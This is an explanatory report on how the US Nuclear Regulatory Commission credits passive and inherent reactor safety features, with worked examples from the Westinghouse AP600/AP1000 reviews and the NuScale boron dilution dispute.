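# How Nuclear Regulators Credit Passive and Inherent Safety, and What an AI Regime Could Credit

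## What passive and inherent safety mean, and what a regulator can give in return

A nuclear power plant makes heat by splitting heavy atoms, and its fuel keeps producing heat after the splitting stops. Most operating plants rely on pumps, emergency diesel generators and trained operators to remove that heat in an accident. Engineers can design a plant to rely less on them by letting water fall from a high tank, letting coolant circulate as hot coolant rises and cold coolant sinks, or using fuel that tolerates the temperatures it would reach. They call such features passive or inherent safety.

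Developers of these designs usually want lighter requirements in return. They argue that if gravity cools the core, the plant should not need the most expensive grade of diesel generator or an evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles. The regulator, which in the United States is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), decides. When it lightens a requirement because a developer has demonstrated a safety feature, it is giving regulatory credit. The developer earns this credit through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for its stated use. Nuclear regulators have long answered requests for credit, and governments that regulate AI may come to face similar ones.

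### Why a reactor that is off still needs cooling

Control rods quickly end the chain reaction, but the fragments of atoms already split are radioactive and keep heating the fuel as they decay. This decay heat starts at about 6 to 7% of full power, according to a public explainer by the nuclear engineer Touran (2011), and nobody knows how to switch it off. For a 3,000 MW thermal reactor (thermal power is the heat produced, roughly three times the electricity), *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (2026) gives 180 to 210 MW. Unless something removes that heat, the fuel eventually melts, as it did at Fukushima in 2011.

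A rule of thumb, the Way-Wigner formula, shows how the heat falls off. Engineering students at BYU, a university in Utah, learn a version with a constant of 0.066:

P / P₀ = 0.066 × [ t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2) ]

P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown, and T is the time the reactor had been running, with both times in seconds. For a reactor that has run for a year (T is about 31.5 million), one hour after shutdown (t is 3,600), the bracket comes to 0.1944 − 0.0316 = 0.1628. Multiplying by 0.066 gives 0.0107, or about 1% of full power.

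For a small demonstration reactor of 35 MW thermal, that is roughly 0.35 MW, enough to boil away about half a tonne of water an hour. For a large plant of 3,400 MW, it is roughly 35 MW, enough to boil away some 55 tonnes an hour. This hundredfold difference is a large part of why developers of small reactors think that conduction and natural air flow will provide enough cooling. The heat also declines slowly. The large plant still produces about 16 MW after a day and more than 8 MW after a week, so its cooling has to keep working for a long time.

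The Way-Wigner formula is useful for little more than a rough estimate of decay heat. Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* warns that the constants vary by several percent between sources, that the results tend to exceed measured heat by up to a factor of two, and that the papers usually cited for the formula do not seem to contain it. *Beta-decay studies for applied and basic nuclear physics* (2020) notes that the method is too imprecise for current safety standards. For a licence application, analysts now multiply each fission product's activity by the energy of each decay and add up the results.

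### Inherent, passive and active

In the 1980s, the nuclear industry used terms such as "passive safety" and "inherent safety" without agreed meanings, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) convened specialists to define them. Their report, *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (TECDOC-626), was published in 1991.

As the specialists use the term, an inherent safety characteristic eliminates a hazard through the choice of materials or design concept. A plant that contains nothing combustible is inherently safe against fire, whatever else goes wrong. Because the claim is absolute, it covers only a named hazard. A reactor has several hazards: the fission products and their decay heat, the core's capacity for a power surge, and the energy in high temperatures, high pressures and reactive chemicals. The specialists thought it impossible to eliminate all of these at practical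 sizes, and they advised against calling any whole reactor "inherently safe". As a check on their own definitions, they required that none would have let anyone describe Three Mile Island or Chernobyl as inherently safe based on what people knew before the accidents.

American usage is looser. The NRC's *Policy Statement on the Regulation of Advanced Reactors* (2008) gives a negative temperature coefficient, which means that the chain reaction weakens as the core heats up, as an example of "inherent or passive means". This property limits the hazard of a power surge but does not remove it. A claim of this weaker kind needs figures for how strongly and how quickly the reaction weakens, and how hot the fuel gets first.

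Where a hazard remains, engineers add systems to control it. An active system, such as a motor-driven pump, needs power, signals or forces from outside. A passive system relies on natural laws, the properties of materials and energy stored inside it. The IAEA group identified three functions: triggering the change from normal to emergency operation, supplying the motive force, and keeping the process going. Many systems perform only some of these without outside help, so the group graded passivity in four categories.

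| Category | Outside trigger or power | Moving fluid | Moving parts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | None | No | No | Metal cladding around the fuel; heat conducted and radiated from fuel to outer structures |
| B | None | Yes | No | Natural circulation through a heat exchanger in a pool of water |
| C | None | Sometimes | Yes | A pressurised tank that injects water through a check valve |
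| D | Trigger signal only, using stored energy | Yes, in cooling systems | Yes | Gravity-fed cooling that starts when a battery-powered valve opens |

Category D is the most lenient. The trigger may draw on batteries or compressed gas but not on running generators, the valves must be single-action, and the system must not need an operator to start it by hand.

A system's place on this scale does not show how reliable it is. The IAEA group wrote that passivity "is not synonymous with reliability or availability", let alone with assurance that the feature is adequate. A loss of outside power cannot make a passive system fail, because it uses none. But a pipe can break, a valve can stick, metal can corrode or slowly deform over decades, and someone can deliberately interfere with it. The specialists disagreed about check valves, simple flaps that let fluid through one way, because some did not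 trust them enough to call them passive. The group decided that the label should describe how a device works, not how reliable it is.

A passive system can also fail when every valve opens but the flow is weaker than calculated. Small differences in density drive natural circulation, so friction or trapped gas affects it more than it affects the flow from a powerful pump. Active systems also let operators make finer adjustments, which the group thought could be particularly desirable in managing an accident. The group disliked the phrase "walkaway safe" and preferred "grace period", meaning how long the plant stays safe with no human action, for a stated set of accidents and a stated dose limit.

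### How analysts test a claim

Design basis accidents are those a plant must withstand using only its safety-related equipment, the class that the NRC holds to the strictest quality rules. The analyst cannot count on a pump outside that class, even though it may well work in an accident. If a passive feature supplies cooling water by gravity in every design basis accident, the developer can argue that the pumps and their diesel generators no longer need to be safety-related.

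A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) covers a wider range of accidents, including ones with several failures at once. Analysts list accident sequences and estimate how often each would happen and with what consequences. One common output is the core damage frequency. A value of one in a million per reactor-year means that one case of core damage is expected per million years of operating such a reactor. The NRC requires a PRA from applicants for design certification, but a low number is not enough for approval by itself. In the NRC's account of a design review, staff judge a design through traditional engineering analysis and use the PRA to complement it.

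Either kind of analysis can supply a source term, which is the amount, kind and timing of the radioactive material that would escape. Analysts use the source term and the weather to calculate doses at various distances. American regulators state these doses in rem (1 rem is 10 millisieverts). An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources, including medical scans. Fuel that retains its fission products gives a smaller source term and so a smaller dose at the site boundary.

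The principle of defence in depth can limit the credit a regulator gives. It calls for several independent layers of protection, so that safety does not rest on any one of them. Even if a developer shows by calculation that the fuel alone retains nearly all the radioactive material, the regulator may still want another barrier in case the calculation is wrong. Many arguments about credit are about how much of the next layer a well-proven layer can replace.

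### Who decides, and at what stage

The NRC's staff do most of the review. They question the applicant, check the analysis and publish a safety evaluation. They include a "newly formed" Office of Advanced Reactors, according to an April press release (NRC, 2026). The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an expert panel created by Congress, reviews the staff's conclusions and gives independent, non-binding advice. The Commission itself, which has up to five members appointed by the President, sets policy.

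In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that narrows the ACRS's role, focusing it on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). First-of-a-kind designs stay within the committee's remit. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections force the NRC to withdraw it, according to Gayed's *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026), an investor newsletter.

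A developer can seek approval in pieces. A topical report deals with one subject, such as a fuel or a computer code, and later applications can cite it once the NRC staff have approved it. A design certification approves a whole plant design as a formal rule, before anyone has chosen a site. A standard design approval is similar in scope, but it is a finding by the staff and has less legal force. None of these allows construction. To build, a company needs either a combined licence, which covers construction and operation together, or a construction permit under the older two-step process. The NRC issues that permit on the basis of a preliminary design, and the company must then obtain an operating licence before it loads fuel. Part 53, a newer set of rules, offers a further route.

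NRC "acceptance" of a passive feature means different things at different licensing stages. In a construction permit, acceptance is provisional. The agency has found the approach good enough for construction to start, but the developer must still provide much of the proof.

### What the Commission has promised

The NRC set out its policy on advanced reactors in a 1986 statement, which it revised in 1994 and 2008. In the 2008 version, it asks for at least the same degree of protection that it requires of plants licensed before 1997. It also "expects" advanced reactors to offer "enhanced margins of safety and/or use simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means".

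The "and/or" lets a designer meet the expectation with wider margins on conventional equipment. The expectation is also not a rule. During the 2008 revision, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, asked the agency to write these expectations into its General Design Criteria, the minimum requirements for plant designs. The NRC declined because it did not intend to raise the minimum. When a North Carolina group argued that the statement amounted to an admission that existing plants were unsafe, the NRC similarly replied that advanced designs need only be as protective as current ones.

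The return for developers is vague. The Commission wrote that the number and nature of its requirements "may depend" on how far a design has certain attributes, such as simpler shutdown and heat removal, slower response to upsets and less need for operator action. It added that listing an attribute did not necessarily mean that specific licensing criteria would attach to it. The burden of proof is much more definite. Applicants are responsible for the research. For a new passive or inherent feature, their tests must show that it performs as predicted, provide enough data to validate the computer codes, and show that its interactions with other systems are acceptable. The Commission also expected emergency planning to complement these features, so in 2008 it was not offering to drop emergency planning in exchange for them.

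### The forms credit can take

Developers have since asked for relief of several kinds, and most applications combine more than one.

- Equipment can move out of the safety-related class, which lets the developer buy and maintain it to less demanding standards.
- The NRC can grant an exemption from a specific rule if the applicant shows that the design serves the rule's purpose in some other way.
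- The emergency planning zone, where authorities plan evacuation and other protective actions in advance, can shrink. In 2019 the Commission voted for zones sized to the reactor, a decision that the industry's trade association welcomed in NEI's *NRC Vote Demonstrates Innovative Approach to Regulating Advanced Nuclear Technologies*.
- A different kind of containment can replace the usual leak-tight building, as with the fuel particles in Kairos Power's Hermes reactor.
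- The control room can have fewer licensed operators, if no accident calls for prompt human action.
- Security can be lighter, with fewer armed guards for instance, if an attacker could not cause a large release.
- The review can be shorter. Under a final rule of October 2026, the NRC lets applicants use an earlier authorisation of a demonstration reactor by the Department of Energy or the Department of War as a further means of demonstrating safety functions.

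These concessions overlap. An exemption is often the legal means of granting one of the others, and a single calculation can support several. For example, a small source term helps the case for a smaller zone, a lighter containment and fewer guards, so good evidence about the fuel is very valuable to a developer. But a mistake in the source term would weaken several protections at once, which gives a cautious regulator a reason to grant the concessions one at a time.

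## Westinghouse AP600 and AP1000: passive cooling with active backups kept under review

In the early 1990s Westinghouse asked the NRC to certify the AP600, a pressurised water reactor of about 600 MW electric and the first passive light-water design the agency reviewed. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, had drawn up requirements for such plants, including that the passive systems work for 72 hours after an accident begins without operator action or off-site help. Westinghouse therefore classed almost all of the plant's pumps, and the diesel generators that supply their backup power, as non-safety equipment, although much of the same equipment is safety-related in older plants.

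The pumps stayed in the design. Operators would use them first in any upset, and the passive systems would take over if the pumps failed. The NRC had to decide how much it could require of equipment left out of the design basis accident analysis.

### From a broken pipe to gravity cooling

Coolant in a running reactor is at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure, so water in an ordinary tank cannot flow into it by gravity. If a small pipe breaks, core makeup tanks, which hold cold water at reactor pressure, start to drain into the vessel. As they empty, the automatic depressurisation system opens valves in four stages to vent steam, and compressed gas pushes in more water from accumulators. Once the large fourth-stage valves bring the pressure close to the containment's, water flows in by gravity from a big tank inside the building. Later, water that has collected at the bottom of the containment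 supplies the core. If no pipe has broken, natural circulation carries decay heat to a heat exchanger submerged in the same big tank.

Every step needs valves to open. Water pressure opens the check valves, and batteries, compressed air or small explosive charges open the others.

### How small the driving force is

The pressure that drives natural circulation is the difference in weight between a cold column of water and a hot one. With round numbers:

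Δp = Δρ × g × h = 100 kg/m³ × 9.81 m/s² × 5 m ≈ 4,900 Pa, or 4.9 kPa

Δρ is the density difference (about 100 kg/m³ between reactor water at 240 °C and at 300 °C), g is gravity, and h is the height of the heat exchanger above the core. A reactor coolant pump that can lift hot water of density 750 kg/m³ by 90 m supplies 750 × 9.81 × 90 ≈ 662 kPa, about 135 times the pressure from natural circulation.

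If gas collects in the cold column and displaces 12 cm of water, the driving pressure falls by about 1 kPa. Flow varies roughly with the square root of the driving pressure, so it drops by 11% in the natural loop and by less than 0.1% in the pumped one. But slower water heats up more in the core, which increases the density difference in the natural loop and reduces the loss there to about 7%. By the same reasoning, if friction is 20% higher than the analyst assumed, the flow is about 6% lower. A plant with decent margins can tolerate one such error, but several could occur together.

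A stuck valve is a more serious problem. On a valve disc 15 cm across, a pressure of 4.9 kPa exerts a force equal to the weight of about 9 kg, while 662 kPa exerts a force equal to the weight of more than a tonne. Taylor (1994) used a stuck check valve as his example when he presented the NRC staff's concerns to the Commission in *Policy and Technical Issues Associated with the Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*. Pump pressure in existing plants can force such a valve open, but a passive plant may not have enough force to do so.

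The staff therefore wanted to treat check valves in passive safety systems as active components, so designers would have to assume that one could fail in addition to the original accident. Taylor cited IAEA failure rates of 3 per million hours to 3 per 100,000 hours, or roughly 3% to 26% over a year. A designer could avoid this requirement by showing a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per year or less. EPRI objected that well-designed check valves would be extremely reliable, although it had earlier endorsed an industry standard that counted them as active. The Commission sided with the staff. Commissioner de Planque warned that designing around valve failures could add complexity and make a system less reliable overall, and the staff agreed to watch for that in each design.

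### Deciding which backups matter

Taylor's paper, SECY-94-084, also set out the main policy, the NRC's "regulatory treatment of non-safety systems", which the staff had developed with EPRI. The staff would not hold the backup pumps and generators to safety-related standards, but they wanted "a high level of confidence" that the important ones would be available. The Commission approved the process in June 1994.

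A backup counts as important if the plant relies on it for any of five purposes. The NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, a chapter of its safety evaluation of the larger AP1000, shows what the process identified.

| Purpose | AP1000 equipment found important |
| --- | --- |
| Meeting rules on two specific events: a reactor that fails to shut down, and a loss of all AC power | A separate actuation system and its power supply, for failure to shut down; nothing for loss of power |
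| Staying safe after 72 hours, and in earthquakes | Small diesel generators, a water tank, a pump and fans, for use after 72 hours; nothing for earthquakes |
| Keeping core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and large releases below 1 in a million | Hand controls for the separate actuation system |
| Keeping the containment working in a severe accident | Hydrogen igniters; insulation around the reactor vessel |
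| Preventing harmful interactions between systems | Nothing |

The frequency limits are probabilistic, while the rules on specific events are deterministic, so the plant must cope with those events however unlikely they are. Under the deterministic test for containment, it must stay leak-tight for 24 hours after core damage begins. Under the probabilistic test, it should fail in no more than about one in ten core damage accidents. The Commission had already given up trying to define a "large release" when Taylor wrote, and he said the staff might need another criterion. The AP1000 review still used the one-in-a-million figure for large releases.

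To apply the frequency limits, the designer starts with a full PRA covering all the equipment. It then builds a "focused PRA", which assumes that every non-safety system that would respond to an accident fails but leaves the frequencies of initiating events unchanged. If the results still meet the limits, the passive systems are sufficient on their own. If not, the designer restores backups to the model until the results meet them, and the NRC oversees the restored backups. The Commission's chairman, Ivan Selin, would have preferred to judge importance from the full PRA.

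When the calculation assumed that all non-safety responses failed, the AP1000 exceeded the large release limit. It met both limits once Westinghouse took credit for the hand controls that let operators shut down the reactor and open the passive systems' valves if the main protection system fails. In this calculation, the plant could therefore meet the limits without its backup pumps but still needed a second way of starting the passive systems.

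Keeping the initiating events unchanged means that ordinary equipment that prevents accidents can also qualify as important. Turbine and feedwater faults contributed 1.4% of the AP1000's core damage frequency and 7.5% of its large release frequency. Westinghouse offered more reliable designs for these systems. The NRC asked for no extra oversight because that oversight is meant to keep standby equipment reliable and available, whereas these systems run continuously whenever the plant is producing power.

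The NRC also used the active backups to compensate for doubts about the passive systems. It added the residual heat removal pumps and their on-site power to the list because the depressurisation and injection valves might be less reliable than assumed and long-term cooling might be weaker than calculated. I think the policy's central bargain was to address the uncertainty that testing left about the passive systems by placing requirements on the active ones.

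For each important backup, the designer writes down what it must do and how reliably. The manual controls went into the technical specifications, the binding operating limits attached to a licence. Most of the other backups got "short-term availability controls", which set test intervals and repair times. An owner that misses one of these repair deadlines does not have to shut the reactor down.

### Testing with scale models

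Nobody could test a pipe break in a full-size AP600, so Westinghouse and the NRC used electrically heated models. SPES-2, in Italy, had the plant's full height and pressure but 1/395 of its volume, and Westinghouse simulated thirteen design basis events there. APEX, at Oregon State University, had a quarter of the height and 1/192 of the volume, and ran at reduced pressure. Flow speed under gravity is proportional to the square root of height, so water in APEX moves half as fast over a quarter of the distance, and events take half the time. The NRC also used Japan's ROSA facility for its own checks, after computer simulations in *Investigation of the applicability and limitations of the ROSA Large-Scale Test Facility* suggested that the facility could reproduce most of the relevant behaviour with few modifications.

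No single test facility reproduces all of a plant's behavior accurately. A full-height facility preserves the gravity head, and APEX was most accurate for long-term cooling at low pressure. The NRC drew on about 75 APEX tests in its review of the AP600 and certified the design in December 1999.

Westinghouse then enlarged the design to about 1,117 MW electric, called it the AP1000, and argued in its 2002 application that the AP600 tests and computer codes still applied. The NRC largely agreed, but its *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP1000 Standard Design* (2004) describes one important exception. With a more powerful core, more steam flows out through the fourth-stage valves, and it can carry liquid water with it. That leaves less water over the core and can delay gravity injection. The AP600 tests did not cover this effect well enough. In its pre-application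 review, the NRC had also found that NOTRUMP, Westinghouse's code for small pipe breaks, lacked acceptable models of it, and the NRC asked for more data.

Oregon State rebuilt APEX with 67% more core power and a 76% larger fourth-stage flow area. Between June 2003 and July 2004, the NRC sponsored eight tests there of accidents beyond the design basis, with two or more passive safety failures at once. The NRC's *APEX-AP1000 Confirmatory Testing To Support AP1000 Design Certification* confirms that the steam carried over a lot of water. When two of the four fourth-stage valves failed, both on the side of the plant away from the pressuriser, the water level fell below the top of the core in some simulated breaks. The core heated up in two of the eight tests, but stayed cool throughout in the design basis cases. The model was known to exaggerate the carry-over by a factor of roughly four to six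 in the lower part of the space above the core, which makes the test harsher than the real plant would be.

### Estimating the chance that the flow is too weak

Analysts can take a valve's failure rate for a PRA from operating records. They have no such records for functional failures, in which a loop's valves all open but its flow is too weak, so they estimate the probability by calculation, following an approach that the European project Reliability Methods for Passive Safety Functions developed in the early 2000s.

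Analysts first define failure, for example as fuel cladding above a temperature limit. They give each uncertain input, such as friction, heat transfer, trapped gas and initial water level, a probability distribution. They then run a thermal-hydraulic code many times with values drawn from those distributions. The share of runs that exceed the limit is the estimated probability of failure, which goes into the PRA alongside the valve failures.

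High reliability is difficult to show because it takes so many runs. If 59 runs all succeed, an analyst can be 95% confident that the system works at least 95% of the time, because 0.95 to the power 59 is just under 0.05. Showing a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and a single run can take hours. Analysts therefore fit a fast approximate model to a smaller set of runs, or concentrate their runs on conditions close to failure.

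The distributions are less reliable, since for many inputs they rest on expert judgement. Sampling also cannot reveal physics that the code leaves out. Varying NOTRUMP's inputs thousands of times would not have shown how much water the steam would carry away, so the NRC insisted on new experiments.

Uncertainty about flow affected the AP1000 review mainly through the PRA's success criteria, such as how many fourth-stage valves must open to keep the core cool. If the calculated flow is higher than the actual flow, a sequence that the PRA counts as safe may end in core damage.

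### What Westinghouse got, and on what terms

The largest concession was on electrical power. The AP1000 has no safety-related diesel generators, and the NRC partially exempted it from the rule requiring two separate connections to the grid. The staff knew that EPRI's reliability target for the standby generators, 0.9, implied worse performance than safety-grade diesels typically achieve, as Taylor noted.

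The NRC also relaxed its definition of a safe shutdown. Its guidance called for safety-grade equipment that could bring a pressurised water reactor to about 93 °C within 36 hours. A passive system that works by boiling a pool of water cannot do that, so the staff accepted 215 °C, provided the plant could hold that state. The NRC accepted both the power arrangements and the higher temperature on the basis of the availability controls for the backups.

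The requirements for the period after 72 hours are stricter. The equipment for extending passive cooling must already be on site, protected from natural hazards, with enough supplies for seven days. EPRI also proposed letting control room operators rely on breathing apparatus, with a thyroid dose limit of 300 rem instead of 30. The staff refused, and EPRI proposed instead a supply of bottled air that would keep doses within the usual limits.

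The Commission in turn rejected the separate reliability programme its staff had wanted for important equipment throughout a plant's life, and relied on existing maintenance and quality rules instead. Taylor (1995), in *Policy and Technical Issues Associated with the Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, acknowledged that those rules did not cover failures of important non-safety equipment caused by design or operating errors. The staff judged this gap small and left it for each licence applicant to address, without making it a legal requirement.

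The process continued after both reviews, and the NRC issued final guidance on it for passive light-water plants in *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems for Passive Advanced Light Water Reactors* (2014). By then NuScale was developing a much smaller reactor, and it would later ask the NRC to accept a design with no safety-grade electrical power.

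## NuScale's design approval: exemptions granted and a late surprise about boron

The AP1000 uses safety-grade batteries to operate its valves. NuScale Power, an Oregon company, designed emergency valves that open when they lose power, and in December 2016 it asked the NRC to certify a plant without safety-grade batteries. The NRC agreed that the plant did not need them. But in February 2020, more than three years into the review, members of the ACRS raised a problem that NuScale had not properly analysed. Boron in the coolant holds down the chain reaction, but the boiling and condensing that cool the core without pumps also separate the coolant into water rich in boron and water with almost none.

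### Five valves and a pool

Each module produces 160 MW of heat and about 50 MW of electricity, according to the ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), and up to twelve modules sit in one large pool of borated water. The core, the pressuriser and two steam generators share a single tall vessel, so the plant has no large coolant pipes to break. Natural circulation drives the coolant even in normal operation. Hot water rises from the core through a central chimney called the riser and flows over the top. It then transfers heat to the steam generator tubes and sinks back to the core through the downcomer, the ring-shaped space around the riser.

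A steel containment vessel fits closely around the reactor vessel, with pool water against its outer wall. If the normal feedwater supply fails but nothing leaks, the steam generators pass the decay heat to condensers in the pool. If coolant does leak, five emergency valves open. Three vent steam from the top of the reactor vessel into the containment, where it condenses on the cold steel and collects at the bottom. The other two, recirculation valves on the side of the reactor vessel, let this water flow back to the core. The core stays cool if at least one vent valve and one recirculation valve open.

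This redundancy is worth a lot if the valves fail independently. Suppose each valve fails once in 1,000 demands. The chance of losing either function is then:

(1/1,000)³ + (1/1,000)² ≈ 1 in a million

Almost all of this comes from the pair of recirculation valves. But if one failure in twenty has a cause that also disables the other valve, the chance that both fail rises to 1/1,000 × 1/20, or 50 in a million. The ACRS considered this one of the plant's most important risks. The valves use a new hydraulic design, and boric acid deposits could foul all of them over years of service. NuScale had already modified the valves after early tests. The tests also covered a blocking device that could jam and hold a valve shut. When it jammed, the main spring still opened the valve once the pressures in the two vessels had evened out. The committee wanted longer tests under operating conditions before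 it trusted the failure rates in the PRA.

### What NuScale asked for and got

Engineers call safety-grade electrical equipment "Class 1E". General Design Criterion 17 requires reliable power for safety functions from both the grid and the plant itself, and Criterion 18 requires that the owner can inspect and test those power supplies. The AP1000 had needed only a partial exemption from Criterion 17. NuScale sought exemptions from both criteria and from the electric power provisions of six others, which cover coolant makeup, residual heat removal, emergency core cooling, containment heat removal, containment air cleanup and cooling water.

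The NRC staff recommended granting all the exemptions. NuScale had first obtained approval of a topical report that set conditions under which a passive plant could do without Class 1E power, and then showed that its design met them. The plant's safety systems need no AC or DC power to start, and its accident analysis takes no credit for operator action during the first 72 hours. The ACRS noted that the plant would be the first licensed without Class 1E power.

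The long grace period also helped NuScale's case for a smaller crew. The NRC normally sets the number of licensed operators by the number of reactors and control rooms, which would be demanding for a plant that runs many small modules from one room. The NRC approved NuScale's Control Room Staffing Plan in June 2021, according to the agency's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval*. NuScale pursued a smaller emergency planning zone through a separate method.

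### How boiling separates boron from water

Boron absorbs neutrons, so operators of pressurised water reactors dissolve boric acid in the coolant to limit the chain reaction. They reduce the concentration over each fuel cycle as the fuel burns up. Control rods are the main means of keeping the reactor shut down, but early in a cycle, when the fuel is fresh, they may not be enough without boron in the surrounding water.

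In a NuScale module that is cooling itself passively, the boron moves as follows.

1. Water boils in the core. Steam carries very little boric acid, so boron accumulates in the core and the lower riser.
2. The steam condenses on the steam generator tubes or the containment wall as nearly pure water.
3. This water collects in the downcomer and the bottom of the reactor vessel, and dilutes what is already there.
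4. The core remains covered and shut down, because the water that stays in it is rich in boron.
5. Something then pushes the diluted water into the core faster than it can mix. The chain reaction may restart, even with every control rod inserted.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the third step can happen. If pure condensate flows at a rate m through a well-mixed mass of water M, the boron concentration C falls from its initial value C₀ as:

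C(t) = C₀ × e^(−mt/M)

The Way-Wigner formula puts a 160 MW module's decay heat at about 1.7 MW one hour after shutdown, enough to boil about 2.7 tonnes of water an hour. If that steam condensed and passed through an illustrative 10 tonnes of borated water, the boron concentration would halve in a little over two and a half hours. The ACRS reported that the boron concentration in the real design's downcomer would fall "within a few hours" below the level needed to prevent a restart.

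Coolant pumps would stir the water and prevent much of this separation, but NuScale's design has none. Its natural circulation depends on water flowing over the top of the riser. When the water level drops below that point, the flow stops, and so does most of the mixing.

### Found in the fourth year

The NRC staff had asked about boron well before 2020. In a follow-up question, they told NuScale to explain how boron would move once the emergency valves opened, and to show how the worst dilution event would affect the core. NuScale's answer was mainly about the core, where boiling raises the boron concentration. In March 2020, a slide presentation by NuScale (2020) still listed "natural Boron redistribution" among the reasons the reactor would stay shut down. That is correct as long as the diluted water outside the core stays there.

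After ACRS members raised the downcomer issue in February 2020, NuScale opened an internal condition report on 27 February. According to the NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation*, the company traced part of the omission to a failure to follow through on recommendations from an early design exercise, in which engineers list and rank the physical phenomena that matter. An effect missing from that list could also be missing from the accident analysis and the PRA.

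At an April meeting, ACRS member José March-Leuba objected that the first repair needed ten valves to work without fail, and called them "10 single failure points", as reported in Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*. In May NuScale submitted a design with holes through the riser wall and different settings for opening the emergency valves. When the water level drops below the top of the riser but stays above the holes, boron-rich water can flow through them into the downcomer. NuScale's analysis showed that this kept the downcomer safe until the emergency valves open, and the staff's evaluation confirmed the result out to 72 hours.

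But once the emergency valves open, some of the coolant moves into the containment and the level in the riser settles below the holes. Only steam can then pass through the holes, so the boron in the downcomer becomes diluted as before. This happens in a range of design basis accidents, including small pipe breaks.

### A dispute over what operators might do

NuScale estimated a core damage frequency of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per module per year of operation, or one event in about three billion years, against an NRC benchmark of 10⁻⁴. In *NuScale Areas of Focus* (2020), a letter of 1 June, the ACRS warned that the large margins "cannot be substantiated at this time". The PRA left out boron dilution, and the new valves and steam generators had no operating record to supply failure rates. The accident that contributed most to the total was a crane dropping a module, and the crane's design was not final.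 The committee declined to judge the plant's safety until NuScale had resolved the boron question. The NRC staff replied in *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020) that they would re-examine the risk results after the design changes.

On 6 July one of the staff's engineers refused to endorse two chapters of the safety evaluation. Lu (2020), in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, examined what would happen if operators tried to refill the reactor after the emergency valves had opened. They could spray cold water into the pressuriser, inject it into the riser or flood the containment, but none of the equipment for this is safety-related. Spraying condenses steam at the top of the vessel and lowers the pressure, so boron-diluted water surges up from below and replaces all the water in the core within a minute.

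Lu put the resulting jump in reactivity at about 21 dollars. At one dollar, the neutrons that fission releases instantly can sustain the chain reaction by themselves, and above that, power rises within fractions of a second. He expected fuel to fail. But his calculations were preliminary and had the injection starting only one hour after the valves opened. Lu and the NRC's managers later agreed in writing that one hour is too short for significant dilution. The calculations are better evidence of how the water would move than of how a complete accident would unfold.

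Lu estimated the core damage frequency at between 0.33E-4 and 0.33E-6 a year, which is 33 to 0.33 events per million years. He gave three inputs:

- The emergency valves open at least once in 1,000 years.
- For a third of the fuel cycle, the coolant holds enough boron for dilution to restart the reactor with all rods inserted.
- Operators wrongly start one of the injection systems between once in 100 and once in 1,000 such events.

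Multiplying these gives 3.3 to 0.33 per million years, so the top of his range is ten times higher than his listed inputs support. His top figure would follow if the valves opened about once a century, which is compatible with his "at least", but he did not show that step. He also assumed that every such error destroys the core. Even his highest figure is below the NRC's benchmark of 100 per million years, but it is about 110,000 times NuScale's estimate, and his lowest is about 1,100 times that estimate. The calculation is therefore weak support for calling the plant unacceptable, as Lu did, but it does show how much NuScale's estimate depended on leaving out one kind of accident.

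His supervisor answered point by point in the NRC's evaluation. A single error could not cause injection, because the containment isolates automatically and operators would have to take several deliberate steps to override the isolation. That put the event outside the design basis analysis, which assumes single failures, and into the PRA. The NRC's research office had looked there for a sequence that could cause a violent power surge. It found one that combined a small pipe break, control rods that fail to insert, emergency valves that fail to open on demand, and operators who lower the pressure by other means and then inject water at an unusually high rate. The staff thought this sequence highly unlikely even compared with NuScale's very low core damage frequency, and they expected even partial insertion of the rods to prevent the surge.

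Lu and his supervisor also disagreed about whether the chain reaction could restart in an undisturbed core, and on this point the staff had more evidence than Lu. NuScale assumed that boiling keeps the water in the core and lower riser well mixed. When Lu assumed instead that 95% of the boron-rich liquid returned to the core, the reactor became critical (the chain reaction sustained itself again) after about 9 hours with one rod stuck out, and after about 20 hours with all rods in. His supervisor cited experiments at VEERA, a Finnish test facility, which showed thorough mixing wherever water boils, and data from NuScale's own scale model. Lu objected that VEERA had only about 10 cm of water above its fuel, while NuScale has about 3 m. The supervisor replied that NuScale had used the tests only to show that boiling water mixes, and had calculated from its own design the height at which boiling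 begins.

The position on recovery was weaker. The staff relied on operating procedures, which a later licence applicant would have to write, to keep operators from injecting water at the wrong time. The ACRS added that operators have no way to measure where the boron is during such an event. Operators don't have to do anything for the first 72 hours. After that they have to return the plant to a normal shutdown state, and they would be relying on calculations to know which water is safe to move.

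Management recorded its 13 August decision in the NRC's *Implementation Guidance for NCP*, the form for staff dissent. Managers acknowledged Lu's "valid technical concerns" but accepted the staff's conclusion that the design was safe enough. Lu continued to dissent. He had also suggested a passive system that would add boron, but his supervisor replied that the NRC should not prescribe a particular design change and that this one was unnecessary.

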